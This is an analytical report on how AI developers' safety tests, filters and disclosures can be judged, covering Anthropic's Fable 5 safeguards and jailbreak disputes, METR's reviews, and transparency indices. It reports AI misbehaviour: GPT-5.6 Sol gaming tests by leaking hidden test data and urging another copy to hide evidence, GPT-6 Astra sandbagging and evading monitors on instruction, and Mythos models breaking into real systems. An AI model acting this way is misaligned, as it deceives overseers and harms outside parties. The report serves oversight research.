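Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after launch, and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8, as they already did for biology and cybersecurity, and that the API would return a reason. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and recorded the change in the system card's change log on 11 June. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction.

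While the safeguard was hidden, nobody outside Anthropic could check the 0.03% estimate, because nothing marked an affected answer. Users can now count the blocks they see, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded switches to Opus in a separate log, so testers had to search for them. Outsiders still can't prove that no hidden safeguard remains, because they would need to compare the public model with a copy they knew to be unaltered.

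### A disputed jailbreak and a stricter filter

Within days of the launch, someone publicly claimed to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) treated the bypass as real, but Anthropic said the demonstration had not got past its classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute, because an alarming answer shows that a filter failed only if the filter was meant to block that answer, and Anthropic did not publish its detailed list of blocked cyber uses until after Fable returned in July.

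Another jailbreak had much larger consequences and led Anthropic to suspend two models. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials about a report by its own researchers. Sources told Axios that the report showed how to reach abilities of the underlying Mythos model that threatened national security (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The next day, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

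Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much less serious problem. It says the researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. On the severity scale that Anthropic proposed in July, a jailbreak that adds no capability receives the lowest rating, "informational", unless there is a special reason to raise it.

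Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Its post lists the models it tested but doesn't include the prompts or the flaws, so readers can't repeat the comparison. There may be good security reasons for leaving them out, but without them the public can't tell whether the government overreacted.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but did not report the number of attempts or how much they varied. The claim is also narrow because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the classifier targets the reported request and leaves the model's ability intact. Anthropic also said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view.

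The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic quantified the benefit but not this increase.

Security specialists had already complained about the original filter. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable had passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's July list includes incident response, log analysis and debugging among the benign uses the filter should allow, so at least some of the transfers Lee described were mistakes by Anthropic's standard.

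Other blocks were deliberate. The list of uses that Fable should block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users includes penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its systems. Anthropic also admits blocking "a large fraction" of low-risk requests that lean towards defence. It calls this a safety margin, meaning that only requests that look clearly safe get through.

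These choices affect how to read any future false positive rate. In its September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Deliberately blocking a penetration tester's legitimate work would therefore not count as a false positive. Anthropic could reach a rate of zero by this definition and still block legitimate work by many professionals. A useful disclosure would report mistaken blocks separately from deliberate blocks of legitimate work.

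### The case for starting strict

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) gives the company's fullest defence of that decision. A precise filter takes time to build because vaccine research and weapons work can look alike. Anthropic says that waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology. Wrongly blocked users are sent to a weaker model, which is a smaller harm than missing an attacker who could contribute to a catastrophe.

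A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the boundary may only unlock something harmless that the filter was blocking as a precaution. OpenAI takes a similar approach with GPT-5.6, starting conservatively and adjusting the safeguards as it learns from real use.

This is a good argument for a temporary restriction in biology, because people who fall back to Opus still have the model they were using before. It is weaker in cybersecurity, where blocking defenders can leave systems exposed. In both fields, the argument depends on the company loosening the filter later and showing that doing so has not let more dangerous requests through.

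Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the biology filter had become a running joke among users by August, and that some said it had stopped their sessions partway through a task over harmless requests. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more benign uses, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model fell by about 85%. The change mainly helps with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

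The 85% reduction is hard to judge because Anthropic didn't publish how often the biology filter triggered before the change. If it had triggered in 2% of sessions, for instance, it would now trigger in 0.3%. Anthropic also didn't publish the filter's recall before and after the change, so the filter may have become more precise, or it may also be missing more of what it should catch. Anthropic said only that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

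Outsiders can check part of this. The anonymous tester says the questions and code are reproducible, so anyone with them could rerun the 120 questions and see whether Fable now answers the one about giraffes. Checking for missed dangers is much harder because it requires dangerous prompts and experts to judge the answers.

Anthropic's later descriptions make the improvement less clear. In August, the 85% figure covered all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it only to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Anthropic also reports there that Fable 5.1's cyber filters produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for flaws in source code. Some of that drop therefore reflects a policy change rather than a more accurate filter. The filters were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

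The same announcement contains a more direct measure of the safeguards' effect on performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well AI agents code, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, its less restricted counterpart, scored 60.9%. Some of that gap may be due to chance, but it suggests that the stricter safeguards can reduce performance even on a general coding test. Anthropic could publish the same comparison for each profession that its filters affect.

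## Can the test results be trusted, and who has checked them?

A high score on a dangerous task is good evidence that a model can do it. A low score is weaker evidence, because the tester may not have drawn out the model's best work, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. A few outside organisations, mainly METR and the UK AI Security Institute, have checked parts of the developers' evidence. In October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one.

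### Weak elicitation

A test score depends on the tester's prompts, tools and computing budget as well as on the model. If the prompts, tools or budget are inadequate, the score will be too low, and a developer may place the model below a threshold that it would cross with better testing.

METR (2026) ran into a related problem when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before the model's release in June. It ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but the tasks weren't hard enough. Mythos 5 solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. It occasionally misread complicated instructions, which better prompts might have prevented. METR still judged, partly from a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said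 a more confident answer would take more time, more tests and more information from the company.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that limited access makes it easier to miss a dangerous ability. When testers can use only the commercial product, its filters hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent enough attempts for a reliable result. Testers see more of the model's ability if they can use a version that doesn't refuse. Reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, also shows them more and helps them tell a refusal from a real failure.

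OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 partly addresses the problem by plotting scores against reasoning effort, which is how much the model thinks before answering. If a score is still rising at the highest effort level, more computing power would probably raise it further. A flat curve is more reassuring, though better tools might still raise the score.

### Recognising a test, and failing it on purpose

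OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Testers can look for these signs in the chain of thought, where a model may write that a task looks artificial. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Mowshowitz says that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so, and thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The evidence doesn't fully support that assumption, since more remarks could also mean that the model mentions tests more often without recognising more of them.

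A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer, its models broke into real systems after discounting evidence that they weren't in a simulation.

One remedy is to make tests resemble real work. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop could be because Astra revealed less.

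OpenAI tested whether its monitors would notice sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on tests. When instructed to sandbag without getting caught, GPT-6 Astra stayed undetected. The model could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

OpenAI, which made the finding itself, stresses that Astra was instructed to do these things, and that in other tests it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so the danger may mostly concern tasks that need little reasoning. Still, OpenAI says it takes the trend seriously and that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz sees no plan to fix this, though he accepts that monitors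 with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it has done so unprompted. A low score is trustworthy if the model was trying, or if testers would have noticed that it wasn't. Trusting Astra's low scores now depends much more on assuming that it was trying. High scores don't have this problem, because a model can't exploit a browser unless it has the ability. Astra's Critical rating in cybersecurity is therefore better supported than the finding that it falls short of Critical in biology.

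### Leaked answers and changed tests

Contamination occurs when test questions or answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a test without having seen the questions, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of them. It would get that quarter right, plus 40% of the rest, and score 55%.

In one documented case, GPT-6 Astra recalled a 2024 software flaw during a hacking test. OpenAI rebuilt the test with newer flaws and Astra stayed well ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory could not explain its whole lead. Unpublished questions offer similar protection against recall while they stay unpublished.

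Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is in a capability test, which at worst leads to needless safeguards, but in a safety test it makes the model look safer than it is. Even without the exact questions, training on similar ones can teach a model to pass a safety test without making it behave well elsewhere. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that outsiders can hardly tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. OpenAI partly guarded against this in its jailbreak test of Astra by using an attacker that it had kept out of the model's training.

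OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores across system cards. In July, for instance, it merged its tests for hate and harassment and renamed its "violence" test "gore". The old "violence" scores therefore measure something different from the new scores for violent crime.

OpenAI deals with this by running older models on the current tests and printing all the results in one table. That makes the columns comparable, but OpenAI uses the latest versions of the older models, so an older model's score can change too. A reader who wants to follow progress over several years has to combine overlapping tables.

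### METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even within a single test, a scoring decision can greatly change the result. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

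Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways.

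| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

How testers count cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person ten hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its time horizon is shorter than ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than ten hours. If the tester leaves out the four cheating attempts, the model succeeds in three of six, so its horizon is ten hours.

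Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated also removed all of METR's data on several informative long tasks, so the interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considers the highest estimate, 270 hours, far outside the range that its tasks can measure. If a model passes most of even the longest tasks, the tester has no harder ones to find where the model starts to fail.

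None of the three ways of handling the cheating is clearly right. Counting it as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. METR also thinks that the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different tester might have seen less cheating.

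METR did not regard any of the figures as robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. That is a sensible way to handle a failed measurement, but the outside check then depended partly on the developer's own numbers.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. Training a model against its chain of thought would encourage it to hide its intentions, and OpenAI avoids doing this. OpenAI also monitors internal use extensively and told METR about incidents, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies too. But METR says a future model with far fewer visible faults could worry it more, because the model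 might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result would therefore be hard to interpret, and METR thinks a test before release can't resolve that uncertainty without deep access to the company's internal systems.

### What outside testers are given

OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 testers different kinds of access. METR used the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also had a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The UK AI Security Institute could read the filters' policies and reasoning, while four private firms could see which layer had blocked each attack. The card also has sections on Apollo Research's tests for sandbagging and on the UK institute's tests of alignment and of how easily people can monitor the model.

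Measuring a model's capability requires a version that doesn't refuse requests, but measuring the filters requires the full product. Letting testers see why each attack failed makes a filter test tougher, as the UK institute's repeated jailbreaks showed.

The time testers get with a model varies widely. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio took 18 days from first access to its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the four private firms spent more than a month on GPT-5.6. Extra time lets testers repeat and debug their work or design new tests for a particular model, but it also occupies the developer's staff and can delay a release.

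The right to publish varies as well, even for the same tester.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | The developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Versions of the model, its chain of thought, OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Review of Anthropic's case on misalignment (October) | Anthropic's internal Risk Report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part, but redacted nothing |
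| Study of AI research at Anthropic (November) | Internal data, staff interviews and the private Risk Report | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check its GPT-5.6 findings only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of that check. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the test as robust formal oversight.

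Formal publication rights are a poor guide to how much the public learns. Anthropic had the most control over the October review and removed nothing, but it redacted most of the best evidence from the November study, which had much deeper access. Testers who see more confidential information have more that the company will want to withhold. In November, though, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

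Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with office space and company hardware. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Outside testers make mistakes too, and publication helps expose them. On 4 August, the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. The institute has since changed that practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which came out alongside an independent report.

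### METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report

The August Risk Report contains Anthropic's fullest argument that a misaligned model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is unlikely. It adds that if it is wrong about some of this, its monitoring and security would probably limit the damage.

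In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

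METR and Anthropic agree on the rating but not on how well Anthropic has supported it. This difference will matter more with each new model, because limited capability stops being reassuring as models become more capable. The evidence for limited capability also comes from capability tests, which weak elicitation and sandbagging can distort.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under the older terms of access, so they did not test the monitoring themselves. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research was very low.

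Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument on misalignment:

- Its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.
- Relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Some misalignment that appears only in certain situations may be harder to find, and more harmful, than it expects.

A single error about evaluation awareness could weaken several parts of the argument at once. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, they could hide abilities during those tests and save any bad behaviour for other situations. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which may catch mistakes in the reasoning but can't replace an outside review, because a misaligned Claude might not point out the evidence against itself.

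### Proposals for deeper checks

To make access easier to compare, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
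| AL3 | Full access, including activations and further training | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

On this scale, METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol itself was at the lowest level, even though it had the raw chain of thought and the railfree version. Higher levels of access would help most with detecting sandbagging. If a model has learned to keep signs of sandbagging out of its written reasoning, its activations may still show them, and further training may bring out abilities it held back.

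Deeper access also creates risks. Testers could leak ways around the filters or carry one company's methods to another, and a malicious tester could use an unrestricted model for an attack. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and secure rooms for reading documents. They also suggest a dedicated contact to reduce the burden on staff. These measures seem proportionate for a handful of trusted testers but would be harder to maintain for dozens.

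Testing a model, even with deep access, can't show what a company does with it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's Risk Report disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with the company's models over eleven months while the bioweapon filters were off. A tester could have examined the public product throughout that period without discovering this.

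Proposals for auditing address this gap by examining the company as well. Brundage and colleagues want professional auditors to see confidential material. They grade audits by how much assurance they provide, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR has already tried something in between for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside the participating companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

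Cotra, who works on such investigations at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs precise claims to check, and Cotra finds companies' claims about losing control of AI too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather outside investigators work like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Companies could then copy each other's safety methods, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which investigators were too friendly to the companies they examined.

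The vague thresholds in companies' safety frameworks support Cotra's objection, since an auditor can't confirm that a risk is "acceptable" if nobody has defined the word. But some claims are already precise enough to audit, such as whether a filter was on for a given group of users or whether the tested version matches the released one. Auditors could start with those while researchers work out how to measure the rest. Readers would still have to take some things on trust under Cotra's approach. METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face, which Cotra offers as an example of openness, explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code.

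## What do developers leave out, and why?

Developers often leave out details a reader needs to judge a result, such as how many questions a test had, how often a filter blocks harmless requests, or what score would have changed the decision to release. They have good reasons to keep some details secret, especially test questions and the exact rules their filters enforce. But those reasons don't apply to most of the omissions, and developers could publish several of the missing details without helping an attacker.

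### How much companies disclose

The broadest audit is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have run since 2023. The December edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, from training data to whistleblower policies. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4% of the scores. Companies could then respond to their draft scores. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

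Companies did even worse on safety, averaging 32% on the five indicators about risks and 37% on the five about mitigations, which are protections added after a model's main training. Only four of the 13 companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well their mitigations worked. None disclosed enough for outsiders to repeat those tests, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

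Disclosure declined less than the 17-point fall suggests, because most of the indicators changed. Only nine stayed the same, while 55 were new and 36 were adapted from old ones. Several also became stricter. A company could once earn a point for saying its model generated text, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

Four companies new to the index also account for a good part of the drop. They averaged 21.5, while the other nine averaged about 49. Companies that write their own reports for the index tend to score higher, and fewer did so. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

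Some of the decline was real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The index is good evidence that disclosure was poor in 2025, but weak evidence that it had become much worse. No 2026 edition appears to be out yet, though Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a journal this year.

For the Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. They judged safety practices as well as openness, and chose for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table compares the two indices for the eight companies that appear in both.

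| Company | Risk indicators met, 2025 | Mitigation indicators met, 2025 | Risk assessment, 2026 | Information sharing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | C+ | B- |
| Google | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | D- | D |
| Alibaba | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | F | D- |
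| Mistral | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | F | D- |

A low grade doesn't prove that a company lacks a safeguard. The Future of Life Institute warns that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. Auditors can also miss what companies have published. When Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat their search for six companies, it found relevant information that the human team had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators per company. Scores also rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their drafts and clarified or updated their disclosures. The experts who gave Mistral an F for risk assessment saw very little evidence of testing, but Mistral may have done tests it hasn't published.

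Rankings also depend on what the auditor counts. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gives xAI about 80%, among the highest scores. It used language models to grade public documents and gave 45% of the marks to safety evaluations and critical risks, the main subjects of xAI's short cards. The Stanford-led index gives about a third of its marks to training data, computing power and other resources, about which xAI discloses almost nothing.

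### What individual reports omit

A model card can cover a subject without giving useful information about it. Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face, which describe a wide range of models and are mostly much simpler than frontier system cards. Over 90% covered technical subjects such as architecture. Of the safety-critical categories for which the researchers give figures, only interpretability (how well people can understand a model's workings) appeared in fewer than half the cards, at about 20%, although they write that such categories often did. About 65% of cards covered safety evaluation and 60% covered bias, though often superficially.

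*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same problem in cards for open-weight models. A typical card warns that the model "may generate harmful content" but doesn't explain how the developer tested the model or when its safety training fails. Deployers need those details to decide which protections to add.

Frontier developers' reports are far more detailed, but they have gaps too. STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists what a reader needs to know about each test. Under the scoring method in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's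 Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had some of the most detailed reports of spring 2025.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. The reporting on any single test did not come close to meeting 16. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 but only 8 of 22 for another, and Google never met more than 5 of 19. No report included an example question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have overturned its conclusion.

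These omissions can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI tested o3 on an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model had to pick one correct answer. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, so the new model seemed no better at virology. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder multiple-answer version, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published after OpenAI's report. But if OpenAI had said that it was using an easier format, readers would have known that the tie might mean little.

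Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on three more, which is much more worrying than a modest improvement on the previous Gemini. In one of the six comparisons, though, the experts took a harder version of the test.

A report can also include a bad result and still give a misleading impression. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that June 2026 card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card includes a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Simula's researchers complain that the card gives this finding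 little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in the documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and see the problem as industry-wide.

Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because those results depend on internal tools, very large computing budgets or settings unavailable to customers. Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about test material in its training data, though it still disclosed more about this than OpenAI or Google.

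### The recurring gaps

The same kinds of information are missing across many of these documents.

| What is missing | Example | What readers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Results both with and without safeguards | Google's card for Gemini 1.5 had only results with safeguards on, according to Bowen and colleagues | How dangerous the model is if someone bypasses the safeguards |
| The score that would have changed a decision | Anthropic named no score at which Mythos 5.2 would have reached CB-2 | Whether the company holds each new model to the same standard |
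| The size of the test and the accuracy of the grader | OpenAI didn't print the number of prompts beside its July scores on gore | Whether a lower score is more than chance |
| Filter policies and error rates in real use | Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by 85% but didn't give the starting rate | How much legitimate work the filter still blocks |
| Models used inside the company | Anthropic said only in general terms that staff had used Mythos widely before its release | What the model could change, and who checked its work |
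| Changes after release | Developers of many models on Hugging Face update the model but not its card | Which version the results describe |
| Documents that come late or not at all | xAI dated its Grok 4 card six weeks after release | Whether the model was safe to use in the meantime |

Public system cards are least informative about internal use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders know little about how developers evaluate and safeguard their most advanced models, particularly those used only inside the company. Such a model might write training data for its successor or change the successor's training code. If it were misaligned, it could make its successor misaligned too, before the public had used either model.

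Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose that companies report which tasks their models do internally, whether the models work unsupervised for minutes or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies would also report whether they have tried to make a model fool its monitors. The proposal covers any model that does sensitive internal work, even if the public can use it too, because a public system card may not cover how staff use the same model.

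The change log in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card shows how a company can document a change after release, in this case to the model's hidden safeguard. It lists the sections Anthropic revised, the footnote it deleted and the passages it kept because they described the original safeguard, so readers can tell which claims apply to the current product. Companies don't always document their changes this way. *Silent Revision* (2026) examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks.

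### The case for secrecy

Once a developer publishes test questions, they can end up in the training data of any company's later models, and nobody can take them back. Good questions about virology or weapons are also hard to replace, because only a few experts can write them. If high scores then come from memorized answers, developers lose one of their best ways of spotting a real increase in danger.

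Details about safeguards can help attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that information meant to help developers fix a weakness can also show attackers which systems to target and how. The danger is greatest when an attack works on many models, or on open-weight models that nobody can patch centrally. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute support this concern, because its testers had access to OpenAI's filter policies and repeatedly jailbroke GPT-5.6. Publishing those policies would give every attacker part of the same advantage. Charnock and Moreno's team add that a misaligned model could use published details to evade the safeguards meant to control it.

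Some results are dangerous to publish. A transcript of a successful biology test may contain the instructions that the filters are meant to block. Even a short summary can be hazardous, as OpenAI feared with its pandemic experts' findings.

Companies also worry about rivals. Disclosing the share of computing power a developer devotes to internal research could reveal its strategy or a new model in training. Charnock and Moreno's team point out that news of a large shift towards internal research might push competitors to speed up their own, which could make everyone less safe. Other motives mainly protect the company. Wan and colleagues suggest that disclosing risks could invite lawsuits, and Mamirov and colleagues note that thorough documentation takes staff time away from the product.

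Accountability can conflict with protection from misuse, which Brundage and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off. Companies usually decide for themselves how to resolve this conflict. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, lets the company redact or summarise results where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". Unless OpenAI says which reason applies, a reader can't tell whether it withheld a finding to prevent misuse or to keep it from competitors.

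### What companies could publish anyway

None of these arguments justifies hiding the number of prompts in a test, the grader's error rate or the date of a change to a filter. An attacker can't work out how to disguise a harmful request from the fact that a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* takes the risk to security seriously, yet still allows public reports to include overall results, system versions, broad types of attack, scoring methods, uncertainty and sanitised examples.

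Competition is a weak excuse for omitting such details when competitors already publish many of them. A company could at least partly meet 16 STREAM criteria by copying the best practices in the three reports that Reed and colleagues studied. IBM, which scored 95, discloses far more than most companies, though it probably has less to hide. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and a small model has fewer dangerous abilities to describe.

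Publishing the score that would change a decision is harder, because developers might tune a model to stay just below it. But OpenAI already publishes pass marks for its four main biology tests, so it evidently thinks the benefits outweigh this risk. Keeping the questions secret would make the test harder to game.

Developers can avoid most of the risk of publishing test questions by redacting them. Anthropic's Opus 4 report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether it tested simple facts or complex planning. One example with the dangerous parts removed would have made that much clearer. Even if a later model memorised the answer, its score would rise by at most about three percentage points. The risk of test questions leaking into training data is also a reason to disclose more about that data, since readers need to know whether a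 model has seen the test.

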